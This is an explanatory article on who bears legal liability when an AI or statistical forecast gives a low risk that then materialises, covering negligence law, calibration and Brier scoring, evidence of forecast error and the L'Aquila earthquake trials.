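# Liability for AI probabilistic forecasts when a stated risk turns out wrong

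## Forecasting tools, the people they affect and the basic rules of liability

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance that an event will happen within a given time, such as a 5% chance that a river floods tonight. Computer models, many of them built with machine learning, now produce such forecasts for floods, illnesses, unpaid loans and violent crimes, and people act on them. Sometimes an event happens despite a low stated chance, and someone is injured or loses money. Liability is the legal responsibility for that harm, which usually means paying compensation. It is harder to settle after a probabilistic forecast than after a plain prediction, because a 5% forecast allows for a flood, so the flood alone does not prove that anyone made a mistake.

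In March 2026 Google began to publish forecasts of flash floods in cities. The model, described in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026), combines global weather forecasts with local facts, such as how well the soil absorbs water, to estimate the risk of a flash flood within 24 hours in a square of 20 by 20 kilometres. General practitioners in England use QRISK3 to help decide whether to offer a patient a statin. This statistical model estimates the patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years from age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other details. American lenders use VantageScore 4.0, a credit score from 300 to 850 that ranks borrowers by their chance of falling at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next two years. Spanish police use VioGén, which grades the risk, up to "extreme", that a victim of domestic violence will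 be attacked again, based on answers to a questionnaire. The grade guides how closely officers protect the victim.

QRISK3 gives its user a probability. The credit score and the police grade are risk scores, which are numbers or categories that represent an estimated probability of harm without showing it.

### From data to harm

Several steps separate a forecast from an injury, and Google's river model, which is older than its model for cities, illustrates most of them. According to Google Research's *Our Models*, the developers trained it on measurements from about 16,000 river gauges, covering 1980 to 2023. The model takes in a year of past weather and seven days of predicted weather. For each of the next seven days, it produces a probability distribution over the river's flow, which gives the chance of every possible range of flows. Flood Hub, the public website, plots only the median,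 the flow that the river is as likely to exceed as not. The distribution stretches much further above the median than below it, so a person who looks only at the median curve does not see the high flows that would cause a flood, or how likely they are.

Flood Hub then labels each gauge with a coloured pin. Bellingcat's *Google Flood Hub* explains that each colour stands for a level of danger. Someone has to choose the cut-offs between levels, and a user who sees only the colour cannot tell whether the estimate is just below a cut-off or far below it.

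Estimated probabilities and alert levels can also change before the water level does. *HaorFloodAlert* (2026) describes a flood-warning tool for the wetlands of north-eastern Bangladesh and a live trial of it from 26 May to 5 June 2026. The tool gave a "HIGH" alert on the first day, when the river was 150 cm below the danger mark, and a day later the river rose sharply to within 23 cm of it. On 28 May the estimated probability fell to 4.4% while the water was still high, because the model responded to a forecast of less rain before the river did. The developers consider this useful for an early all-clear but risky if people relax too soon.

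Someone then uses the label to decide, for example, whether to evacuate, treat, lend or post a guard, and harm sometimes follows. Three parties are involved. The developer builds and supplies the tool, and so controls the model and usually the number and the label. The deployer, such as a medical practice, a bank or a police force, uses the tool in decisions that affect others. The affected person bears the harm, often without having seen the forecast. One person can have two of these roles. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that AI plays a part in the treatment. Unlike the patient, the driver had some control over the risk.

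Forecasters often miss events. For comparison with their own model, Zlydenko and Cohen estimated how well the US National Weather Service's flash flood warnings perform on a grid of 20-kilometre squares and 24-hour windows. They found that 44% of the warnings preceded a recorded flood, though this figure is too low because the record came from news reports, which miss some floods. The warnings caught 22% of the recorded floods, so a rule that made forecasters pay for every flood without a warning would make them pay for most floods.

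### A campsite beside a river

A simple example helps distinguish the legal concepts. The operator of a riverside campsite consults a flood tool, which shows a 5% chance that the river will overflow its bank tonight. Evacuating the site would cost 20,000 euros. A flood would cause a loss of 200,000 euros if the site were occupied, and evacuation would prevent all of it. The operator does not evacuate. The river overflows, flooding the site and injuring a camper.

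Was staying a sensible decision? Meteorologists have a standard way to answer, the cost-loss rule, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, traces back to work from 1952. The user faces four possible combinations of action and event:

| | River stays within its bank | River tops its bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator evacuates | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Operator stays | €0 | €200,000 |

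Suppose a precaution costs C and averts a loss of L from an event with probability p. Evacuating costs C whether or not the river floods. Staying costs L only if it floods, so it costs p × L on average. Evacuating is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. For the campsite, C/L is 20,000/200,000, so the operator's warning threshold, above which the precaution is worth taking, is 10%. At 5%, staying costs 10,000 euros on average and evacuating costs 20,000.

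An operator who follows the rule can still be flooded. Across 100 nights on which the chance of a flood really is 5%, an operator who always evacuates spends 2 million euros, while one who always stays loses about 1 million in about five floods. Better forecasting can reduce that expense, but *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that even a forecaster who knew the true probability would still incur some, because the outcome remains unknown.

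Thresholds differ between users. The same paper applies the rule to possibly faulty answers that someone could send for review. If the chance of a fault is 30%, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%. For severe weather, *GenCast* gives typical cost-to-loss ratios of roughly 1% to 20%. A nursing home on the same riverbank, with a threshold of 2%, should evacuate on the forecast that justifies the campsite operator in staying. A developer who calls a 5% risk "low" has therefore chosen a label that suits some users but misleads others.

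The calculation assumes that the tool's probabilities match how often floods happen (calibration). It also depends on whose losses are included in L. If the 200,000 euros cover only the operator's buildings and bookings, they leave out injuries to the campers. If those likely injuries add more than another 200,000 euros, the threshold drops below 5% and under the rule the operator should evacuate.

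### Negligence and financial loss

Few disputes about AI have reached the courts, so lawyers mostly reason from older law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that explains how English law applies to new technology, restated that law in July 2026 in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Its position is largely unchanged from the January consultation draft, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The taskforce defined AI as technology that is autonomous, meaning that nobody has fixed its outputs in advance. A set formula such as QRISK3 probably falls outside that definition, but this makes little difference because the taskforce concluded that ordinary principles can deal with most AI cases too.

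The main principle is negligence, liability for harm caused by a breach of a duty of care. A claimant has to prove every part of it:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant, or a class of people that includes the claimant, a legal obligation to take reasonable care. Nobody owes such a duty to the whole world.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell below the standard of care, the level of skill and care that a reasonable person in that role would show.
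- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened but for the breach. Courts relax this test in some cases where proof is impossible.
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss of a kind the law recognises, and a foreseeable one. A careless forecast that harms nobody gives nobody a claim.

In an AI case, a breach of duty can occur well before the model produces an output. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* reports that the inquiry also covers whether someone took reasonable steps in selecting the model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. A professional may also be negligent for not using a tool that competent colleagues would have used. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* distinguishes developers of narrowly targeted applications, who are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, from developers of general-purpose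 models, who cannot foresee every use. A flood tool is a narrowly targeted application. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* lists among the statement's more surprising points that software updates could support a duty of care on an application's developer.

Recovery depends heavily on the kind of loss. Courts readily compensate bodily injury, property damage and the financial loss that follows from them, such as the camper's lost wages while in hospital. Pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or property damage to the claimant, is much harder to recover. The claimant generally needs a special relationship in which the defendant assumed responsibility towards them. A café near the campsite that loses a week's trade because the campers have gone home would normally get nothing.

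Negligence law is more open to complaints about missed floods than about false alarms, because a missed flood injures people and wrecks caravans, while a needless evacuation usually causes only pure economic loss. If the tool had shown 15%, the operator had evacuated and the river had stayed low, the operator would have lost 20,000 euros, but no person or property would have been harmed.

### Words, contracts and liability without fault

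A forecast is a statement, so it can fall under negligent misstatement, the branch of negligence that covers careless statements on which another person reasonably relied. The developer must have assumed responsibility to an identifiable person or group. HSF Kramer add that the developer will generally need to know that people are likely to act on the information for a known purpose. A custom forecast for campsites meets these conditions more easily than a map anyone can view online.

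An AI model is not a legal person, so a court must first decide whether its output is anybody's statement. It probably is where a business presents the tool as communicating on its behalf. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, someone who only passes on a result as AI-generated, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably bears no responsibility for its accuracy. The article also reports the taskforce's suggestion that courts should look for carelessness in design, testing and deployment, not in the output. That approach suits probabilistic forecasts, since it is hard to call a single forecast of 5% careless from the number alone.

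Between businesses, a contract will often settle liability before negligence comes up. As quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), contract will generally be "the primary basis on which liability for harm is allocated". A developer that promises a stated level of accuracy, for instance, is in breach if the tool falls short, however much care went into it. Developers can also use terms and notices to disclaim liability, but English law limits this. A business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and between businesses an exclusion of liability for other losses holds only if it is reasonable. A disclaimer under the flood forecast might therefore defeat the operator's claim for ruined caravans but not the claim of the camper, who in any case has no contract with the developer.

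Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. In this field it applies mainly to defective products, and in England it probably does not cover standalone software. Where it does not apply and no one is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", according to the statement quoted by Freshfields. Here, the camper bears that risk.

### Crime and professional discipline

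Carelessness can be a crime as well as grounds for compensation, but the bar for a crime is far higher. For deaths, *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service of England and Wales, requires an existing duty of care, a negligent breach of that duty, a reasonably foreseeable "serious and obvious risk of death", proof that the breach caused the death, and conduct so "truly exceptionally bad" that it deserves criminal punishment. Even very serious errors of judgment are not enough.

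Under the guidance, a mere possibility that something is life-threatening is not an obvious risk, and it is arguable whether a 5% chance is a mere possibility. The jury must also assess the risk based on what the defendant knew at the time. In *R v Rose* (2017), the Court of Appeal quashed an optometrist's conviction because the trial had taken into account what a proper examination would have revealed. The camper in the campsite example survived, so this offence could not arise there, but some countries, including Italy, also punish negligently caused injury.

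Professional discipline is a separate process. CLIC's *Gross negligence manslaughter*, a guide to Hong Kong law, says prosecution is reserved for cases where an ordinary reasonable person would think a civil claim or internal disciplinary action inadequate. A body such as Britain's General Medical Council can restrict or remove a doctor's right to practise even if no patient was harmed, but it doesn't award compensation. Most people who develop forecasting models don't belong to a licensed profession, so discipline tends to fall on the doctor who used the forecast rather than the engineer who built the model.

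### What the flood leaves open

Applied to the flooded campsite, these rules raise questions that the flood itself cannot answer:

- Was the 5% forecast wrong, and how could anyone show it from one night?
- Did the number, or a label such as "low", lead the operator to drop a precaution they would otherwise have taken?
- Is "5%" a statement of fact, which can be false, or an opinion, which perhaps cannot?
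- Did the developer owe a duty of care to the operator, or to a camper who never saw the forecast? Would it matter if the developer were a public weather service?
- What would a careful forecaster have done differently?
- Would a better forecast have prevented the injury? A forecast of 8% would still have left the operator below the threshold, and one of 12% would not.
- If someone must pay, is it the developer, the operator who followed the cost-loss rule, or both?
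- How would developers change their forecasts if courts made them pay, and should the law protect a forecaster whose probabilities are well calibrated?

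## When a stated probability can be called wrong

A single event, such as the flood at the campsite, can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. For any forecast in between, the event raises or lowers the probability that the tool is faulty, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### What one flood shows

The true risk is the share of nights like this one on which the river floods. When a sound tool shows 5%, the true risk is 5%. If the true risk is 20% when a faulty tool shows 5%, a flood after that forecast is four times as likely with the faulty tool as with the sound one.

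How strongly the operator should now suspect the tool depends on how strongly they suspected it before. Suppose 1,000 campsites have such tools and 100 of the tools are faulty, so the chance that any one tool is faulty starts at 10%. On a night when every tool shows 5%, about 20 of the 100 campsites with faulty tools flood, and about 45 of the 900 with sound tools. Of the 65 flooded campsites, 20, or 31%, had a faulty tool. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

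The flood triples the probability that the tool is faulty, but the tool is still more likely to be sound. That falls short of the civil standard of proof in England, which requires a claimant to show that a fact is more likely than not. The result depends on the assumptions. If a fault meant a true risk of only 8%, the probability of a fault would rise from 10% to 15%. If the tool had shown 0.1% instead of 5%, and a fault still meant a true risk of 20%, it would rise to 96%. A single event is therefore much stronger evidence against a developer whose tool gave a very low risk.

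Dry nights are evidence too, and they favour the tool. When the stated risk is 5%, a dry night is a little more likely if the tool is sound (95%) than if it is faulty (80%), so about eight such nights offset the evidence from one flood. Anyone who looks only at the night of the flood ignores this evidence and shows outcome bias, which means judging a forecast by how things turned out instead of by what the forecaster knew at the time.

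The starting figure of 10% has to come from other evidence, such as the tool's test results or the failure rate of similar tools. A camper and a developer will disagree about that figure, but their disagreement matters less as the record gets longer.

### What a record shows

If a tool's 5% forecasts are sound, 200 of them should produce about 10 events, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3. Thirteen events would be unremarkable, but 20 would be strong evidence of error, since a sound tool would produce 20 or more in only about 0.3% of such records. Twenty events are also about 60 times as likely if the true risk is 10% as they are if it is 5%, which would raise an initial 10% probability of that error to 87%. A record can also indicate the size of an error, since a true risk of 20% should have produced about 40 events.

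This arithmetic assumes that the forecasts are independent, but floods often aren't. One storm can flood 15 campsites in a night, and those 15 floods are closer to one piece of evidence than to 15. The arithmetic also assumes that nobody picked the record because it looked bad. Among the records of 400 sound tools, about one should have 20 events by chance. A short record is weak evidence either way, because in 20 forecasts of 5%, a sound tool has at least two events, double the expected number, about a quarter of the time.

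A forecaster is calibrated when, at every level of probability, events happen about as often as forecast. About 5% of the events given a 5% probability happen, about 30% of those given 30%, and so on. Calibration is therefore a property of many forecasts together. Even under perfect calibration, about 30% of the events given a 70% probability do not happen, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes in its survey of forecasting with large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots).

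The usual measure of how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies is the calibration error. An analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability, finds the gap between that probability and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its group. If the event occurs after 20 of 200 forecasts of 5% and after 30 of 100 forecasts of 30%, the gaps are 5 and 0 percentage points, and the calibration error is about 3.3 points.

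### The Brier score

Calibration is only one part of accuracy. The most common overall measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. The table scores a flood tool over five nights, next to a forecaster who gives 20% every night.

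| Night | Tool's forecast | Flood? | Tool's squared gap | Squared gap for a constant 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | No | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 5% | No | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | **0.043** | **0.16** |

Five nights are far too few to rank the forecasts. If the river had flooded on night 5 instead of night 3, the tool would have scored 0.263, worse than the constant forecast.

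Over many forecasts, a forecaster gets the best (lowest) average Brier score by stating the true risk. If the true risk is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% scores 0.16 on average, and one who says 5% scores 0.1825. The difference of 0.0225 is the square of the 15-point error. The score can therefore also serve as a penalty that encourages candour. Counting right and wrong answers has no such effect, as *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) shows with an event whose true probability is 60%. Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Both are in effect predicting "yes", so both are right 60% of the time, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.4.

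A Brier score means little without a comparison, because some questions are harder than others. The natural benchmark is a forecaster who always gives the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six language models, without web search, on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. On questions about events after the models' training, four versions of Anthropic's Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always giving the base rate scored 0.216, so the Claude models improved on it by only about 0.03. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists a score of 0.136 for a leading language model on another set of questions, ForecastBench. Those questions may have been easier, so the lower score doesn't show that the model forecasts better than Claude.

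### Calibrated and useless

Always giving the base rate is also the simplest way to be calibrated but useless. Suppose a river floods on 20 of 100 nights in a very wet season. A forecaster who gives 20% every night is perfectly calibrated. A better tool gives 5% on 80 nights, 4 of which have floods, and 80% on the other 20, 16 of which have floods. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it has resolution, the ability to separate dangerous nights from safe ones.

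In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that show the difference:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Resolution is the average squared gap between the observed frequency in each group of forecasts and the base rate. Uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the base rate, and equals 0.16 here. The constant forecaster scores 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16, and the better tool scores 0 − 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.07.

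A developer could truthfully advertise either product as "calibrated", but the better tool saves money for the campsite operator, who evacuates at any risk above 10%. With a constant 20% forecast, the operator evacuates on all 100 nights, at a cost of 2 million euros. With the better tool, the operator spends 400,000 euros evacuating on 20 nights and loses 800,000 in the four floods that come on the other nights, for a total of 1.2 million.

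### Subgroups and reference classes

A tool can be calibrated overall, have decent resolution, and still be badly wrong for some of the people who rely on it. Suppose it gives 200 forecasts of a 5% flood risk and 10 floods follow, the number expected. Of those forecasts, 150 are for campsites on the main river, where 3 floods follow (2%), and 50 are for campsites on its tributaries, where 7 follow (14%). An operator on a tributary should have evacuated each time the tool gave that forecast.

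Checking each place separately may not reveal the problem either. *Predictions as statements and decisions* points out that forecasts can pass one check that groups them by stated probability and another that groups them by circumstances, yet fail a check that groups them by both. For example, two campsites might each receive a flood forecast of 10% on half the nights and 30% on the other half. Site A floods on 20% of nights whatever the forecast. Site B never floods after a 10% forecast and floods 40% of the time after a 30% forecast. Across both sites, floods follow 10% of the 10% forecasts and 30% of the 30% forecasts. At each site, the average forecast is 20% and floods occur on 20% of nights. But a camper at site A on a night with a 10% forecast faces twice the stated risk.

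Computer scientists have proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration, which Qiao and Valiant's *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020) describes as calibration on every subgroup of the population that a computation can identify. The standard is hard to test because small subgroups can look miscalibrated by chance. If the true risk is 5%, a group of 50 forecasts will have 7 or more floods about 1% of the time, so an expert witness who divides a record into 100 such groups should expect about one to look like the tributaries. A poor result in a subgroup is stronger evidence of miscalibration if someone had a reason to suspect that subgroup before looking at the data.

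Forecasts about AI itself may be a real example of a bad subgroup. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year at 5%. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI then solved one. Like the campsite flood, this was a 5% event that happened, which by itself is weak evidence that the forecast was wrong. But Alexander adds that forecasters with excellent general records have underestimated AI progress every year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI scores on mathematics and other tests were also far into the upper tail of experts' predictions. Some experts told Alexander that they see no special problem. Still, repeated misses in one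 direction are much better evidence than a single miss, and a good record on elections and sport does little to offset that evidence.

It is even harder to call a probability wrong when it concerns one person. Suppose 8% of 55-year-old men have a heart attack within ten years. The figure is 12% among those with a certain cholesterol level, and 18% among those whose fathers also had early heart attacks. A perfectly calibrated tool could give any of these numbers to a man who belongs to all three groups. This is the reference class problem. Narrower groups give more relevant figures, but they contain fewer people, and the narrowest contains only him, so its frequency is either 0% or 100%. The true risk of a flood, defined earlier by "nights like this one", also depends on which nights are counted as similar.

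So a claim that 8% was the wrong number *for him* is a claim that the tool should have used his cholesterol or his family history. A court can investigate whether the developer had that information, whether it would have changed the forecast, and how much it would have cost to collect.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test whatever the weather does. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that Hart found in 1995, and reports that journals had rejected Foster and Vohra's paper many times on the ground that the result "cannot be true".

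The proof treats forecasting as a game. Each day a forecaster announces a chance of rain, choosing from a fixed list such as 5%, 15%, 25%, up to 95%. An opponent, the "rainmaker", decides whether it rains and tries to ruin the forecaster's calibration. Both remember everything that has happened so far.

In an easy version of the problem, the forecaster knows the rainmaker's plan. The plan may involve chance ("after two dry days, rain with probability 70%"), but the forecaster can work out each day's probability and announce the nearest number on the list. Whatever the plan, the frequencies of rain settle close to the announced numbers over enough days.

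John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, applies to two-player games with finitely many moves. If a player who knows the opponent's plan can always secure some result, then a single randomised strategy secures that result against every plan, even when the player doesn't know which one the opponent has chosen. In forecasting, the opponent is an imagined rainmaker who controls the weather. The theorem implies that one method of choosing forecasts partly at random keeps the expected calibration error small against every rainmaker, and so against any actual weather. The method must be partly random because a rainmaker who could predict each forecast would make every one wrong by more than 50 points, by sending rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and sunshine whenever it was above.

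Hart's proof guarantees an expected calibration error of at most 1/N after N³ days. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10 percentage points therefore takes 1,000 days, and 1 point takes a million. The proof shows only that a method exists, but Foster, Hart and others later constructed explicit ones.

Later work partly reinforces the result and partly answers it. Qiao and Valiant cite several papers that extend the original result to tests that check calibration on selected subsets of days as well as on the whole record. Qiao and Valiant also proved a limit on how fast a forecaster can become calibrated against every possible sequence of weather. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2022), the most constructive reply, gives a procedure that takes another forecaster's numbers and, as Hart summarises it, is guaranteed to beat that forecaster's Brier score by the amount of the forecaster's miscalibration.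 If an expert scores 0.18, of which 0.03 is miscalibration, the procedure keeps the expert's resolution, corrects the calibration, and scores about 0.15 in the long run.

A developer can also produce an uninformative calibration record without game theory. If a model states a 5% flood risk for 100 nights with a true risk of 10% and 100 nights with no risk, about 10 floods will follow the 200 forecasts, which matches the stated 5%. A developer who relies on a calibration record, in court or in a sales brochure, should therefore also have to show resolution, for instance by getting a better Brier score than always forecasting the base rate would.

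### When conditions change

A tool's record shows how well it forecast under the conditions at the time. Suppose floods followed 50 of a tool's 1,000 forecasts of 5%. A town upstream then builds an embankment that sends more water towards the campsite, and the true risk on nights when the tool forecasts 5% rises to 20%. If 4 floods follow the next 20 forecasts, the complete record is 54 floods in 1,020 forecasts, or 5.3%, which is still close to the stated risk. Yet if 5% were still the true risk, 20 forecasts would be followed by 4 or more floods less than 2% of the time. A developer who checks only the complete record will notice the change very late. Google's river model cannot have learned from an embankment built in 2025, because its training data end in 2023.

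The most capable models also fail to predict some changes. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) gave about 30 language models the rising part of various series and asked for a range of future values. It then correlated the models' capability with how well they forecast, on a scale from +1 (more capable models always do better) to −1 (they always do worse). The correlation was −0.62 for simulated epidemics that grew faster and faster until a public health measure stopped them, and +0.61 for series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop. The more capable models recognised accelerating growth and extended it further, so their upper estimates were far too high when the growth stopped.

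Real data gave similar results. More capable models did worse when shown American house prices up to December 2005 and asked to forecast the next three years (−0.67). They did better at forecasting pre-vaccine measles outbreaks two weeks ahead (+0.64), but worse at twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). Knowledge of the subject did not reliably help. When forecasting Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could end it, but then followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

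Ordinary scoring can hide this weakness. Merrill and colleagues found that, in a simulated strategy game, more capable models scored better on yes-or-no questions about the distant future but worse on their whole range of predicted values. Scoring a question such as "will prices be higher than today?" penalizes a huge miss no more than a narrow one. The size of the miss matters greatly to a lender whose credit model assumes rising house prices, and a good Brier score from the boom years would not have revealed the risk of a large one.

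### How well AI forecasters do now

On general questions about politics, business and science, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets the same questions for AI bots and professional human forecasters. In the summer 2026 round, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that luck could easily produce (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The points come from the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities, so a gap of 0.26 means that the bots gave the actual outcome, on average, about 99.7% of the probability that the professionals gave it. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points, which corresponds to about 82%.

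The strongest individual forecasters are still human, with professionals taking the top four places and six of the top ten. Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question, so parity between the best bots and professionals is no evidence about the accuracy of a product that a bank or council buys.

Other comparisons give similar results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system whose performance on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that several systems had probably matched superforecasters, but noted that the human forecasts date from 2024. De Neufville, who works with one of the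 competing companies, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest.

These contests score calibration and resolution together, and the evidence on calibration alone is more mixed. Yang and colleagues asked models to forecast 1,367 events, about three quarters of them sporting, and gave them news reports and betting prices. The strongest models had calibration errors of about 4 points, compared with about 7 for the betting market. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions with no news or prices and told them to be calibrated. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time, depending on the model. The missing information probably accounts for much of the difference, so a calibration figure from one set-up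 may not apply to another. Both tests used models from 2025.

Models that look equally accurate can also differ in calibration. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four leading AI agents made similar predictions across the tournament's 104 matches and could not beat the market, but differed sharply in calibration. Training is one likely cause. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that developers often reward a model only for being right, which penalizes a confident error no more than a cautious one and can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves. Adding a Brier score to the reward corrects this incentive. Calibration is therefore partly the developer's choice, so poor calibration is easier to treat as a failure of care.

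### Five different faults

Someone who says that a forecast was "wrong" may mean any of several things, and each calls for different evidence.

- Wrong input. A broken gauge reports a low river, or a clerk enters the wrong age for a patient. This is the one fault that a claimant can often prove from a single case: run the tool again with the correct data, and if 5% becomes 20%, the original number was wrong whether or not the river flooded. Language models can supply false inputs from memory. When Yang and colleagues asked about past events, almost all the weather events that Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to remember were false.
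- Bad model. The inputs are right, but the model turns them into the wrong probability, or into one no more informative than the base rate. The evidence is a long record on cases that the developer did not use to build the model, with both the calibration error and a Brier score set against the base rate.
- Stale model. The model was sound until the river, the patients or the economy changed. The recent part of the record shows this, and the developer's monitoring logs show whether anyone looked.
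- Wrong subgroup. The probabilities hold for users in general and fail for a group that includes the claimant. The claimant needs separate results for that group, and preferably a reason, such as too few tributaries in the training data, why the tool would fail there.
- Misleading label. The number is right, but the user sees "low" or a green pin and takes it to mean safe. No calibration record can reveal this fault. The evidence is the cut-off behind the label, compared with the risk at which the people who read it would have acted.

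## False reassurance and the L'Aquila earthquake trials

The best-known trials over how a low risk was described followed the earthquake that struck L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, on 6 April 2009 and killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged six scientists and a government official with manslaughter, arguing that their reassurances had persuaded residents to stay indoors. No AI tool was involved, but an AI forecast could lead to an injury through similar steps. In L'Aquila, experts estimated the risk, an official described it in simpler words, and residents decided whether to sleep indoors.

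### The week before the earthquake

The tremors began in December 2008 and became more frequent. Crispi's legal commentary on the case, *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (2018), counts about 50 in January, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. Seismologists call such a series a swarm. People in L'Aquila traditionally left their houses after a strong shock and stayed outside for hours in case a stronger one followed, and they taught their children to do the same.

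In late March Giampaolo Giuliani, a local technician who measured radon gas escaping from the ground, announced that a large earthquake was close. Seismologists considered his method unsound, but the prediction caused panic. On 30 March a magnitude 4.1 shock, one of the strongest so far, hit the area. The regional civil protection office responded with a press release saying it expected no more shocks.

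Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national Civil Protection Department, telephoned a regional politician the same evening to complain about the press release, which claimed something nobody could have known. Investigators were recording his calls for an unrelated inquiry. He said he was sending Italy's leading earthquake experts to L'Aquila, mostly as a media exercise to calm people down. He expected them to say that a hundred magnitude 4 shocks were better than silence because they released energy. Prosecutors later investigated Bertolaso as well, and a court acquitted him in 2016.

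The experts belonged to the Major Risks Commission, which advises the department. They met for about an hour on the evening of 31 March. The charge, set out in the judgment of the Tribunale di L'Aquila (2012), quotes them as concluding that a strong shock like the one that hit the region in 1703 was improbable in the short term, though they could not absolutely exclude it. They also saw no reason to regard a series of small shocks as the precursor of a large one.

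Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, was far more definite, telling a television interviewer that there was no danger and that scientists kept assuring him the situation was favourable because the tremors were continuously discharging energy. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014), he recorded the interview a few hours before the meeting but it aired afterwards, so viewers could easily have taken it for the experts' verdict. He did not correct it at the press conference after the meeting.

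Two more shocks came at 22:48 on 5 April and 00:39 on 6 April. Crispi puts both at about magnitude 4, no stronger than the shock of 30 March, so they seemed to confirm that the tremors were not getting stronger. According to the prosecution, people who would have gone outside a week earlier now stayed in bed. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32.

### How likely a large earthquake was

Seismologists who later estimated the risk agreed that a large earthquake had been unlikely. Seth Stein of Northwestern University told *Discover* that, historically, small earthquakes like those at L'Aquila had a less than 2% chance of leading to a bigger one. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2009), in *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions*, gave a 2% to 5% chance that a moderate earthquake is followed by one at least as large. That range overstates the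 chance of a disaster because it includes harmless cases, such as a magnitude 4.1 shock followed by a 4.3.

Thomas Jordan chaired an international committee on earthquake forecasting that met in Italy after the disaster. Skepticblog's *Litigation threatens scientific progress* (2012) quotes his estimate that, in the week before the earthquake, raising an alarm was over 100 times more likely to be a false alarm than not raising one was to miss a large earthquake. If p is the chance of a large earthquake that week, then (1 − p)/p is more than 100, so p is less than 1%. Jordan also estimated that the swarm had raised the probability to perhaps 100 times its long-term average. If p was close to 1%, that average was about 0.01%. An honest description of the risk had to include both that it was very low and that it was far higher than usual.

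Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, assessed whether the earthquake risk in L'Aquila was high enough to justify evacuating the city. They combined an earthquake forecast with estimates of how many people collapsing buildings would kill, then applied the cost-loss rule. They put the cost of evacuation at 500 euros per person per day and the value of a life at 1 million euros, so evacuating for a day would be worthwhile only if each resident's chance of dying was above 500/1,000,000, or 1 in 2,000. The risk was lower than that, even on the night of the earthquake. They concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective and that precautions should concentrate on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

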